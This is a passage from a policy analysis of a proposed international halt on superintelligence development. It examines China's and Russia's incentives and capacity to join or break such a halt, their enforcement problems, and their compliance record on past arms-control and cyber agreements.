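Scher and colleagues' proposal offers China much more than the others do. China would be a founding member with a veto, its inspectors would have access to American data centres, and the United States would be under the same limits. Being behind in AI would matter less if the leading country could no longer turn its lead into superintelligence.

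Even if China and the United States had equal votes, letting each keep its chips would leave the leading American laboratories with about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. They could use it to run existing models on a larger scale and to race ahead if the agreement collapsed. China would have to trust the United States to keep its word despite this advantage, or trust inspectors to give enough warning if it didn't.

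A Chinese negotiator would therefore have good reason to ask for a cap on each country's total compute, or for the right to buy more chips under supervision. The MIRI draft already allows supervised purchases. More chips would make the halt fairer to China, but they would also increase the risk to the United States, because China could build superintelligence faster if it broke the agreement.

This bargain has the best chance of surviving China's rise, because it doesn't depend on an American lead or on a threat that weakens with time. The draft's restrictions on chip research would also slow that rise. But if China caught up with the United States, it would need less time to win by cheating, and it could veto inspections on its own territory. The bargain would then hold only if Beijing thought superintelligence too dangerous to build, even with a real chance of building it first.

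No American government has made an offer like this. Beijing's rejection of Amodei's terms is therefore weak evidence about how it would answer one.

### Could Beijing enforce a ban at home?

If Xi signed a halt and meant to keep it, he would have tools to enforce it that an American president lacks. In 2020, Chinese regulators blocked the stock-market listing of Ant Group, a huge financial technology company, at the last minute after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised the country's financial regulation. A government with that power could also order a leading AI company to cancel a training run. The Party also has committees inside technology firms and research institutes, which could pass on its orders and watch for violations.

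China might also accept foreign inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites in China alongside Chinese authorities, though these are not independent of the Communist Party. A halt could use a similar arrangement, in which Chinese regulators would be judged by their competence and openness rather than their independence.

Ant was a single famous target, however. Under the MIRI draft, officials would have to find every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and keep watching for new ones. China has so far enforced its AI rules unevenly and in campaigns. Regulators follow the Party's priorities, and well-connected companies or local officials can press them to ignore violations.

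Local governments in China would often want AI companies to continue work that a halt banned. Beijing rewards local officials for growth, investment and prestige, all of which AI companies bring. The province of Anhui backs the speech-technology company iFlytek, and Guizhou has built up a cloud computing industry. When Beijing ordered cuts in air pollution between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. This changed only when the central government sent its own inspectors.

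Central inspectors could do the same for data centres, though a forbidden training run would be harder to recognise than a smoking chimney. A treaty could supply local officials with equipment, training and standard procedures, which would make local evasion easier to notice without any public accusation.

Companies have their own reasons to cheat. They work in a fiercely competitive industry with thin margins, and they can't easily predict when the state will punish them. Their internal oversight is often too weak to stop determined managers. A company might use grey-market chips to split a large training run into parts that each fall below the reporting threshold, then combine the results. Companies have reportedly ordered H200s even though Beijing has discouraged it, which suggests how far their wishes can differ from the state's.

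The armed forces are a separate problem because they answer to the Party's Central Military Commission, while civilian ministries regulate AI companies. Xi chairs the commission and could impose a ban himself. But commanders who expected the Americans to cheat would want to keep some research going, and military secrecy would help them hide it, especially since the MIRI draft treats military data centres more leniently. These are inferences from incentives and institutions, not evidence of an existing plan to evade a ban.

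Washington would struggle to tell whether a violation was Chinese state policy or the work of local officials disobeying Beijing. A local official in Guizhou might allow a hidden computing cluster as a favour to a company, and it would then make sense for Washington to help Beijing's inspectors. But if Beijing had ordered the project, that help would warn the people running it.

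## Would Russia join, and could it break a halt on its own?

A halt could start without Russia, as the MIRI draft proposes, but not without China. Russia still matters because it has nuclear weapons and a veto in the UN Security Council, and because a halt that lasts for decades gives weak competitors time to catch up. In their main statements on AI, Russia's leaders neither accept nor reject a treaty that would bind everyone. The statements do show that the government wants its own models and doubts that anyone can slow the technology down.

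### Putin takes back "ruler of the world"

At an open lesson in Yaroslavl on 1 September 2017, Vladimir Putin said of AI, "Whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." *Quote of the day by Vladimir Putin on AI* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) still presented the remark this July as a guide to his thinking.

Putin revised it on 26 November 2026 at AI Journey, the annual conference of Sber, Russia's largest bank. He said the situation had "changed dramatically" and that having even the newest AI no longer guarantees technological superiority. According to Pravda.ru (2026), he added that a country must also reorganise its management, industry and public services so that people and autonomous systems work well together.

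A leader who is losing the AI race has an obvious reason to play down its importance. Pogled.info's *Путин се отказа от прогнозата си от 2017 г* (2026), a Bulgarian commentary, describes Putin's revised forecast as partly a sober judgement and partly a move forced on a country that struggles to make advanced chips and can't outspend American companies. Pogled.info is a minor outlet, but its explanation is plausible. Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) reports that Putin also complained in the speech that frontier models keep getting more expensive, and warned that banks lending to such projects might not get their money back. These remarks suggest he is unlikely to stake Russia's budget on superintelligence.

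If Putin means what he said, Russia would have less reason to break a halt. In the two-state illustration, halving the value of victory lowers the risk at which cheating stops being worthwhile from 10% to about 5%. But if an American victory would also harm Russia less than he once thought, he has less reason to want a halt at all.

### Sovereign models and the genie

Putin's firmest commitment is to sovereign models, which Russians train and control. He said Russia must never again let someone abroad press a button and make everything stop working. Kommersant (2026) quotes him recalling how foreign partners "simply left" and put Russian businesses in a difficult situation. He also fears that models trained on foreign values will quietly pass those values on to millions of Russians.

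As early as 2023, Putin warned against a Western monopoly on AI, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West’s “AI monopoly”*. At a Kremlin meeting in April 2026, he linked AI to national defence and demanded that Russians carry out the whole cycle of developing and training foundation models, as www1.ru's *The Kremlin Discusses a Complete Transition to Sovereign AI* (2026) reported.

Putin said in November that Russia must protect its infrastructure and citizens without trying to block technologies, which he called "simply impossible to do", in the translation by TASS's *IN BRIEF*. He was discussing regulation at home, not responding to a treaty proposal. He also wants rules on what AI agents may not do without a human. He takes some dangers seriously, and Interfax (2026) quotes him saying that experts call October 2026 "black October" because of a surge in cyberattacks that used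 AI.

Two other officials responded more directly to the American calls for a slowdown. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, wrote on 12 September that nobody can put the genie back in the bottle, according to Argumenty i Fakty (2026). Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused AI developers of being disingenuous about their fear that AI will destroy humanity. He finds it easier to imagine AI software crashing aircraft or destroying a nuclear power station. The radio station Govorit Moskva (2026) reports that Medvedev thinks states should agree on principles for using AI, but that he called this impossible because of corporate greed and insatiable human passions.

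Neither man sets Russian arms-control policy. Dmitriev's job is to attract investors, which gives him a reason to tell them the boom can't be stopped. But an official who believed superintelligence would kill him presumably wouldn't talk this way, so the remarks are modest evidence that the danger isn't a priority in Moscow.

Deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov came closest to setting out terms for cooperation. In October he objected to Washington calling AI "super intelligence", which he said departed from the principle that humans should control significant decisions. He also complained that a few states and corporations were concentrating the technology in their hands. He told Sputnik that Russia's approach rests on the sovereign equality of states, non-interference in their internal affairs, and developers' compliance with national law (*Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super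 Intelligence'*, 2026).

The MIRI draft conflicts with all of these, because it sets up a two-member council and puts foreign inspectors in Russian laboratories. The earlier draft is closer to what Alimov wants because it gives Russia a seat, although Russia couldn't block inspections under it.

Moscow's line isn't entirely consistent. Six weeks after Alimov's complaint, Dmitriev used Trump's vocabulary to advertise Russia's cheap energy "for SI".

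### What the three leaders signed in Shenzhen

Xi, Putin and Trump met in Shenzhen in November, the first meeting of the three countries' top leaders, according to Xi. Sinocism (2026) lists the four points of their joint declaration. The leaders committed to reforming the UN and planned to increase supplies of refined petroleum. They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. They also reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

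The declaration doesn't mention AI, although Trump and Xi discussed it in their own meeting at the same summit. The omission proves little because the text is short, but it fits the pattern in which Washington and Beijing treat AI as a matter for the two of them. The nuclear dialogue would be a natural place to bring Russia in. The point about the court is less encouraging because it describes state consent as paramount. Although this concerns courts, governments that insist on consent there are unlikely to welcome inspectors who can overrule them.

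### How capable is Russian AI?

Russia's best-known models are GigaChat, from Sber, and Alice AI, from the search company Yandex. Maxim Oreshkin, Putin's deputy chief of staff, says Russia leads in AI alongside the United States and China and that its models may trail by about six to 12 months, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. This would put Russia roughly level with China, whose models trail American models by about seven months on Epoch's figures. Oreshkin gave no measurements, and his claim is hard to believe given Russia's resources.

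Sber, a Russian bank, managed to buy only 9,000 graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI, after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Microsoft bought almost 500,000 in 2024 alone. *Paranoia lui Putin în raport cu tehnologia*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul, takes both figures from Radio Free Europe. Stanford University's AI index ranked Russia 28th of 36 countries, behind Luxembourg and Ireland. These figures are about a year old, and Sber's purchases don't include chips bought by Yandex or the armed forces, or chips that Russia already had. Still, 9,000 is less than one in 2,000 of the frontier AI chips that Epoch counts worldwide.

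About 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of Russia's digital workforce, left the country in 2022. Most were probably not AI researchers, but Russia has so few AI experts that losing even a small number matters. According to Adevărul, no Russian university is in the world's top 200 for AI research, though Putin says Russian scientists are among the most cited in the field. Gateway House's *The Kremlin* (2026) counts 38 Russian AI companies, which the state still funds. The economist Vladislav Inozemtsev told The Times that state support is risky for a company because it may face charges of bribery or embezzlement if a project fails.

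Energy is supposed to be Russia's advantage, and Dmitriev declared the bottleneck "solved" in his post about cheap power. Two days later, Putin named shortages of electricity, grid capacity and complex components as the bottleneck in AI, according to Vedomosti (2026). Both can be right, because gas reserves can't power a data centre until someone builds the plant and the lines. Putin called for new nuclear plants, large and small, and for partnerships between the state and business to build data centres quickly. Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions* (2025) reported that he had linked nuclear power to AI computing a year earlier. Neither reactors nor partnerships would give Russia the advanced chips that sanctions keep out.

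### Could Russia break a halt alone?

Russia could easily break the rules of a halt. Suppose Sber's 9,000 processors were as fast as H100s and were all used for one training run, at the speeds the MIRI draft assumes.

| Size of the run | Time needed | For scale |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | About 3 hours | The draft's limit on further training of older models |
| 10^24 FLOP | About 31 hours | The draft's ceiling for new models |
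| 10^25 FLOP | About 13 days | About 30 models had passed this by 2025 |
| 10^26 FLOP | A little over 4 months | A hundred times the ceiling |

The real times would be longer, because some of Sber's chips are probably slower and the bank needs many of them to serve customers. But even at a tenth of the speed, Sber alone could pass the draft's ceiling in under two weeks.

If the leading companies can't build superintelligence with hundreds of thousands of chips, Russia won't soon build it with thousands. The danger grows if the halt lasts and methods keep improving. If compute requirements kept falling threefold each year, then in a little over three and a half years 9,000 chips could do what takes 500,000 today (3^3.66 is about 56).

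That is a pessimistic estimate, because the threefold rate reflects the work of researchers all over the world, most of whom would stop under a halt. Russia would have to find the improvements itself with a small and depleted workforce. Matching today's frontier still wouldn't give it superintelligence. AI systems that do research could speed up Russia's progress, but they also need chips.

Russia would therefore look for shortcuts. The easiest is to download a model with published weights and train it further. Several Chinese companies have released such models, and nobody can recall the copies. Russia could also steal the weights of a stronger model and skip the original training run. Either way, it would start from a model someone else had built before the halt, and would need chips and researchers to go beyond it.

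Russia most needs more chips, and China is the obvious supplier, but for now China has few to spare. After Washington tightened its controls in November, a procurement executive at a large Chinese technology company told the magazine Caixin that Chinese AI was in "a precarious position" without overseas data centres, because domestic chips still perform much worse than Nvidia's. If China's chip industry catches up, Russia's shortage will ease.

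### Why refuse a deal that helps you?

A halt would help Russia more than almost any other large country, because Russia has little chance of winning the race. In the two-state illustration, with a 5% risk of catastrophe, an open race is worth −0.45 to a state with an even chance of winning and −1.4 to a state with no chance. A halt is worth 0 to both, so the state with no chance gains about three times as much from it. Russia might lose less than the illustration suggests if China won, but it would still gain from a halt.

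A halt would also let the Kremlin keep pursuing much of what it wants from AI. Putin talks mostly about spreading AI through the economy and easing Russia's labour shortage. The state also wants better censorship, and its internet regulator planned to spend more than $29 million on an AI system that blocks online content. Existing models can do a lot of this. Russia's main sacrifice would be strong models of its own, because if it stopped training now, it would have to rely on its current weak models or on stronger foreign ones. Putin keeps warning against that dependence on foreign models.

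Russia would be safer if the United States and China halted, whether or not it joined them. It could therefore stay out and demand something in return for signing. It might ask for an end to sanctions, a seat on the council, or concessions over Ukraine, on which Russian, Ukrainian and American negotiators resumed talks in Abu Dhabi in November. There is no public evidence that Moscow has linked AI to any of these, since nobody has offered it a halt to sign.

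This bargaining works only if the leaders need Russia's consent. If they would halt without it, Russia has little leverage. And if its refusal caused the halt to collapse, Russia would be back in a race it is almost certain to lose. Officials who scoff at the danger have an advantage when bargaining, because a government that seems unafraid of superintelligence can threaten to walk away more convincingly than one that has admitted fear.

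The MIRI draft would allow supervised chip purchases, which could tempt a country under sanctions because joining might get it more chips than it has now. Washington would then have to decide whether it is safer for Russia to have more chips under inspection or fewer chips without it.

Russia could also make money by hosting companies that wanted to continue work banned elsewhere. Dmitriev already advertises Russia's energy, and he told the AI Journey conference that Chinese and even American partners were interested in joint projects, including data centres. But a haven would also need chips and researchers. Members of a halt would normally refuse to sell chips to a country outside it, and a researcher who has lost a job in California may not want to move to a country that so many programmers have left. Russia would probably attract only a few determined teams, though under a halt even those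 could be enough to cause alarm.

### What the veto can and can't block

The UN Security Council can authorise force and impose sanctions that bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members, including Russia, can veto either. Russia could therefore protect itself or another country that broke the halt, perhaps in return for access to the results. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN expert panel that monitored violations of sanctions on North Korea, and the panel had to close.

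If a halt relied on the Security Council for enforcement, Russia could veto any action against a violator. The veto matters less if the halt has its own procedures for sanctions and force, as the MIRI draft does. The United States, Europe and China could stop selling chips to a violator without asking the Security Council. But without the Council's approval, countries outside the halt would have no duty to join the sanctions, and a military strike would be much harder to justify legally.

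### How far could China bring Russia along?

China could do more to limit what Russia can build than to change Russia's stated position. Some economists already fear that Russia will become permanently dependent on China for advanced technology, according to The Times' report in Adevărul. If Beijing joined a halt, it could withhold chips and cloud computing from Russian developers and stop Chinese companies from publishing new model weights. Beijing would lose little by refusing to export chips as long as they are scarce in China.

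Getting a Russian signature would be harder. In Shenzhen, Xi told Putin and Trump that great powers should respect each other's core interests and stay out of each other's domestic affairs. He would find it awkward to demand inspections in Russia a few months later. China also abstained when Russia shut down the North Korea panel, so it doesn't always oppose Moscow, even over monitoring a neighbour's nuclear programme. A Chinese threat to cut off technology would also give Putin another reason to worry about relying on foreign technology, which would strengthen his case for sovereign models.

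China would press Russia to comply only if it cared enough about the halt to strain a valuable partnership. If China had signed reluctantly, it might use Russia's non-compliance as an excuse to leave, or continue its superintelligence work there.

### Marginal player or spoiler?

The case for ignoring Russia is that it has few chips, can't make good ones, and has models well behind the leading ones. The coalition that Scher and colleagues have in mind could do much of its enforcement by blockading chips, without any fighting. On this view, waiting for Russia to sign would waste time.

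Those who see Russia as the country most likely to undermine a halt can reply that the halt would give it more influence in AI than it has ever had. Russia could be the largest military power outside the agreement. It is already under sanctions, so the threat of more would deter it less. It also has capable state hackers and, most importantly, a nuclear arsenal. The coalition could threaten to bomb a forbidden data centre in most countries, but few governments would want to carry out that threat in Russia.

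The two views differ mainly on how much computing power a dangerous model needs. If it takes hundreds of thousands of advanced chips, Russia can be left out of the agreement for years, and the coalition should concentrate on keeping chips away from it. If a few thousand chips and a stolen or published model are enough, Russia could break the halt, but so could many other countries, though Russia would be the hardest of them to stop.

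On present figures the first view is closer to the truth, so a halt could begin without Russia, though it couldn't safely leave Russia out for decades. The joint data centres Dmitriev talks about deserve more attention than his remark about the genie, because if Chinese or American partners filled one with advanced chips before a halt began, Russia could keep the chips and refuse to sign.

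## How well have China and Russia kept earlier security agreements?

Neither China nor Russia has ever been bound by a halt on superintelligence, so the closest evidence of how they would treat one is their record on earlier agreements about weapons and hacking. Moscow has secretly broken some agreements for years and kept others under inspection. China has accepted far fewer limits, and most accusations against it remain unproven.

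Many of those accusations come from the U.S. government. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) covers events in 2024. The department uses "violation" for a firm finding and "concern" where the facts or the law are uncertain. These judgments are one party's and rest partly on intelligence that outsiders can't check. The department also found that the United States had kept all its own obligations. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticized an earlier edition for offering little evidence.

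### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans its members from developing, making or keeping biological weapons and requires them to destroy any they have. The Soviet Union joined when the convention took effect in 1975. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where Moscow has a veto.

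The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. An organisation called Biopreparat hid much of the work behind civilian drug and vaccine research, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US officials suspected a weapons accident, and from 1984 the State Department formally accused the Soviet Union of breaking the convention. Western governments learned how big the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russian President Boris Yeltsin confirmed the programme's existence in April 1992, 17 years after the convention took effect.

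The Soviet violation is proven, but the U.S. State Department's belief that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons programme is not. The department believes that Russia absorbed the Soviet programme instead of dismantling it. It points out that Russia has never declared its military biological sites and is renovating one where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. This shows secrecy and capacity, but the published evidence doesn't show that Russia has such weapons now. Moscow denies having any and accuses the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. When Russia asked the Security Council to investigate that claim in 2022, only China voted with it.

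### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991, inspectors had watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet. Inspections could continue until 2001, after which each side relied on satellites and other intelligence.

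According to the United States, Russia began flight-testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, around 2008. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some weapons, and over short distances from a mobile one. Neither kind of test alone showed that the missile broke the treaty. Washington raised the matter privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, about six years after the tests began.

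Russia at first said it didn't know which missile the Americans meant. After the United States named the 9M729, Russia acknowledged the missile but said its range was only 480 kilometres. In January 2019 it displayed the missile's canister and launcher, but the display could not show how far the missile flies. Most of the evidence is secret, but NATO's members, several of which have capable intelligence services of their own, endorsed the American finding.

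Russia also accused the United States of cheating, saying that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. The United States left the treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it used a version of the same launcher to test a cruise missile that the treaty would have banned, which gave the Russian complaint some support.

Russia violated the INF Treaty with its 9M729 missile after inspections had ended, but its interests had also changed. Putin complained in 2007 that neighbouring countries were acquiring the kinds of missiles that Russia had given up. Continued inspections might have detected the 9M729 sooner, but they could not have removed Russia's objection to the treaty.

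### Novichok and the stockpile Russia did destroy

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their chemical weapons and destroy them under inspection by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes, and in September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of it.

Russia had left out the Novichok agents, a group of nerve poisons that Soviet chemists developed in secret. Six months after the OPCW's announcement, one of these poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian officer who had spied for Britain, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. A woman unconnected to the dispute later died of it. The OPCW's laboratories confirmed the poison's identity but didn't say who had made it. Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and the U.S. State Department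 (2018) certified Russia as non-compliant because of the attack. In 2020, German, French and Swedish laboratories, and then the OPCW, found that a poison from the same group had made the opposition leader Alexei Navalny ill.

Russia denied both attacks and denied having a Novichok programme. It suggested that Britain or another Western country might have made the Salisbury poison. It also asked for a joint investigation, but the other OPCW members voted this down. A British public inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Putin must have authorised the attack on Skripal.

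Governments had reason to suspect the gap in Russia's declaration from the start. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on the programme, made its existence public in 1992, before Russia signed the convention. No member used its right to demand a challenge inspection. Inspectors did their job well at the sites Russia had declared and verified the destruction of a large stockpile there, but a small undeclared stock survived for two decades.

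### New START, from 18 inspections a year to none

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each. Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). They also exchanged data twice a year and sent each other thousands of notifications. Both sides used these rights for a decade, and neither found a breach serious enough to end the treaty.

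Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In May 2021 Russia accused the United States of exceeding the treaty's limit on launchers and bombers by 101, according to RBC's *Рубио обвинил Россию в многолетнем нарушении СНВ-III*. Washington said it had converted the disputed weapons so that they no longer counted. In August 2022 Moscow closed its sites to American inspectors and argued that Western sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. Washington declared Russia in violation on 31 January 2023. Three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western arms for Ukraine, but promised to stay within the numerical limits.

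The United States then stopped sending Russia data and telemetry and revoked its inspectors' visas. According to the U.S. State Department, these were lawful countermeasures that Washington would have reversed if Russia had returned to compliance. The department could not confirm that Russia stayed under 1,550 warheads throughout 2024, and thought Russia might have slightly exceeded that limit.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. Liang, Kimball and Flatoff report in *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* that Russia says it will hold its forces steady if the United States does. A senior American official denied any informal deal to keep the treaty's limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*. Under older agreements, the two countries still warn each other of missile launches.

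Russia broke this treaty openly, so no one had to detect the violation. A dispute over Ukraine finally ended the inspections. A halt meant to last for decades would have to survive many such disputes.

### Has China tested nuclear weapons in secret?

China carried out 45 nuclear tests between 1964 and 1996. It then declared a moratorium and signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions. The major nuclear powers take this to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. The treaty has not entered into force, partly because neither China nor the United States has ratified it. Its monitoring network of more than 300 stations already works, but short-notice inspections of suspect sites can't take place until the treaty is in force.

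In 2019 the State Department expressed only "concerns" about China's nuclear test site. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* describes the first direct accusation, made on 6 February 2026. Thomas DiNanno, the department's senior arms control official, said China had conducted a test on 22 June 2020 and muffled it to hide it from seismic stations. Another official, Christopher Yeaw, cited a magnitude 2.75 seismic event near the Lop Nur test site and said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion.

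Robert Floyd, the head of the test ban organisation, disagreed, saying that its network had identified no event matching a nuclear test that day and that later analysis had not changed this, according to Ynet's *US claims China conducted secret nuclear weapons test in 2020* (2026). The network can reliably detect an explosion of about 500 tons of TNT. A magnitude of 2.75 would indicate an explosion of only a few tons in hard rock, though a muffled explosion of several hundred tons could look similar. Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) judges the available data inconclusive and says nobody has independently confirmed the accusation.

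China's envoy in Geneva said his country had "always adhered" to the moratorium, the Star Tribune reported. Beijing called the accusations "outright lies" and a pretext for American testing, according to SpaceWar. The claim of a pretext is somewhat plausible because Trump had threatened to resume tests more than three months before his officials made the accusation. But Washington may have delayed the accusation for years to protect its intelligence sources.

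In private, China has been less rigid. A Wall Street Journal report summarised by Kommersant describes confidential talks in which the Americans proposed radiation and seismic sensors. Scripps News' *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* cites a source who says Chinese officials were the first to suggest such visits. If that is right, China may accept some foreign access to sensitive sites. It still refuses to discuss limits on its arsenal of about 600 warheads as long as the United States and Russia have several thousand each. It may be just as reluctant to accept a halt while it is behind in AI.

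### Missile exports and chemical declarations

China promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that restrict exports of missiles able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. In 2000 it promised not to help any country develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons. Nobody inspects such exports, so foreign governments have to use intelligence, customs records and company records to check compliance.

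American intelligence concluded that China shipped short-range M-11 missiles to Pakistan in the early 1990s, and Washington imposed sanctions in 1993. China denied breaking its promise and linked its restraint to American arms sales to Taiwan. After 2000, the complaints shifted from whole missiles to parts and from the state to companies. *U.S. Cites Arms Control Compliance Concerns* (Rosa Hernández and Quinn, 2022) reports, for example, that the United States sanctioned three entities in China in 2021 for supplying Iran, North Korea and Syria. In such cases, China rejects American sanctions as illegitimate and points to the export law it passed in 2002. The 2025 compliance report has no finding on China's missile exports.

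This looks like a partial improvement, although a government can also blame its companies to avoid responsibility. The US government has argued for decades about whether the Chinese government approved particular sales, ignored them or didn't know about them, and it would have the same argument about a hidden data centre.

China also joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, declared former production sites and has since accepted hundreds of OPCW inspections, mostly of its large chemical industry. In older reports, the State Department accused China of not declaring the full extent of its past programme. More recently, the United States has worried about Chinese military research on toxins and on drugs that could incapacitate people, and it raised the issue with other members of the convention in November 2024. China says it complies fully. It complains that Japan has been slow to remove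 chemical weapons abandoned on Chinese soil in the Second World War, and that the United States finished destroying its own stockpile only in 2023, years after the original deadline.

The U.S. State Department believes China had an offensive biological weapons programme from the 1950s to at least the late 1980s, which would include several years after it joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1984. China has never acknowledged having such a programme. The department says it doesn't have enough information to tell whether China eliminated it, so this remains a concern rather than a finding of violation.

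### The 2015 pledge against commercial cyber theft

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal business secrets for the benefit of its own companies. The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage. It set up a hotline and regular talks between ministers but no means of verification, so American officials and security companies had to judge compliance from the intrusions they could see.

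In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that successful intrusions by 72 groups it believed to be in China had fallen by about 90% in two years. However, the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge.

That timing has several possible explanations. In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, and by the summer of 2015 it was threatening sanctions. Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and fighting corruption, which would have stopped officers from selling stolen secrets on the side. Some of the hacking moved from the military to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers are harder to spot, so part of the apparent fall may be activity that FireEye didn't detect. Xi may already have decided to reduce the hacking for these reasons and used the pledge to announce it.

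In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China was well outside the agreement, but that the number of attacks had dropped a great deal since it was made. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with stealing from more than 45 technology companies and government agencies, and said they had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing said the United States had fabricated the charges. No court has tested them, because the men are not in American custody.

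The pledge probably reduced one kind of Chinese hacking for two or three years. China's restraint weakened as relations deteriorated and a trade war began, when it had less to lose by displeasing the United States.

### The record that Beijing and Moscow cite in return

Chinese and Russian officials accuse the United States of breaking promises too. In 2002 it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had limited missile defences for 30 years and which Moscow considered the foundation of arms control. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although international inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was complying. In 2020 it left the Open Skies Treaty, under which members flew unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Russian analyst Igor Korotchenko accuses Washington of dismantling the whole arms control system,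 according to a Russian state media report, *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026).

The United States left the ABM and Open Skies treaties legally, giving the required notice, and it accused Russia of violating Open Skies before withdrawing from it. Leaving a treaty openly is less deceitful than cheating on it, because the other side knows about it. Russia has left agreements openly too. It quit the treaty on conventional forces in Europe in November 2023 and withdrew its ratification of the nuclear test ban treaty that year. In 1994, when Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but it later broke that promise.

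The legal difference would still do little to reassure a Chinese leader considering a halt, because a halt would have to outlast many American presidents. The Iran deal lasted less than three years after its limits took effect, and it ended because the United States elected a president who opposed it. Iran could not have prevented this by complying more carefully. China would want protection against American withdrawal for the same reason the United States would want protection against Chinese cheating.

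### What predicts compliance?

The delays in the table are from the alleged or proven start of a breach to the first formal or public accusation.

| Agreement | Foreign inspectors on site? | Value of what the state gave up | Outcome | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty, 1988 to 2001 | Yes | High, but both sides gave it up | Kept | None |
| INF Treaty after 2001 | No | Rising for Russia | Broken, according to NATO | About 6 years |
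| Soviet biological weapons | No | High in Soviet eyes | Broken, as Russia later admitted | About 9 years |
| Russia's declared chemical weapons | Yes | Low | Destroyed | None |
| Russia's Novichok agents | Only at declared sites | Useful for assassination | Kept in secret, according to Western governments | About 21 years |
| New START to 2020 | Yes | Moderate, with equal limits | Kept | None |
| New START inspections from 2022 | Russia refused them | High in wartime | Openly broken | About 6 months |
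| China's test moratorium | No | Rising as its arsenal grows | Disputed | More than 5 years |
| Pledge on commercial hacking | No | High for Chinese industry | Kept in part, then broken, according to Washington | About 3 years at most |

States behaved best where foreign inspectors could visit. This is partly because governments that intend to cheat avoid agreements with strong inspections or keep their secrets away from the declared sites. But inspectors also make cheating harder. The Soviet Union could not have hidden a missile force from inspectors as easily as it hid laboratories that no one inspected. If China or Russia refused to accept inspectors under a halt, that would therefore be a warning sign.

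States also comply more readily when the weapons they give up have little military value. Russia's ageing chemical stockpile was costly to guard and of little use against a nuclear-armed enemy, so Russia lost little by destroying it. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that states mostly comply with treaties because most treaties require little that states would not have done anyway. If so, a good general record of compliance is weaker evidence than it seems that a state would comply with an agreement that requires a lot.

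Fear of exposure has only sometimes restrained China and Russia. American charges and the threat of sanctions probably helped to reduce Chinese commercial hacking. But Russia used Novichok against Navalny two years after its attack in Salisbury had led other countries to expel more than 100 Russian diplomats. Neither government admitted a breach at the time. A government can easily deny an accusation when the evidence is secret, so exposure deters only a state that expects its accusers to convince others and then impose painful penalties.

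Reciprocity worked best when each side could see the other complying. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed their missiles together under the INF Treaty. The United States and Russia each stayed roughly within New START's limits while the other did, even after inspections had ended. Suspecting the other side of cheating can likewise encourage a country to cheat. Soviet scientists who worked on biological weapons later said they had assumed that the Americans were secretly doing the same, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise. This is partly why American data centres would need to be inspected under a halt.

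### Where the comparison with superintelligence fails

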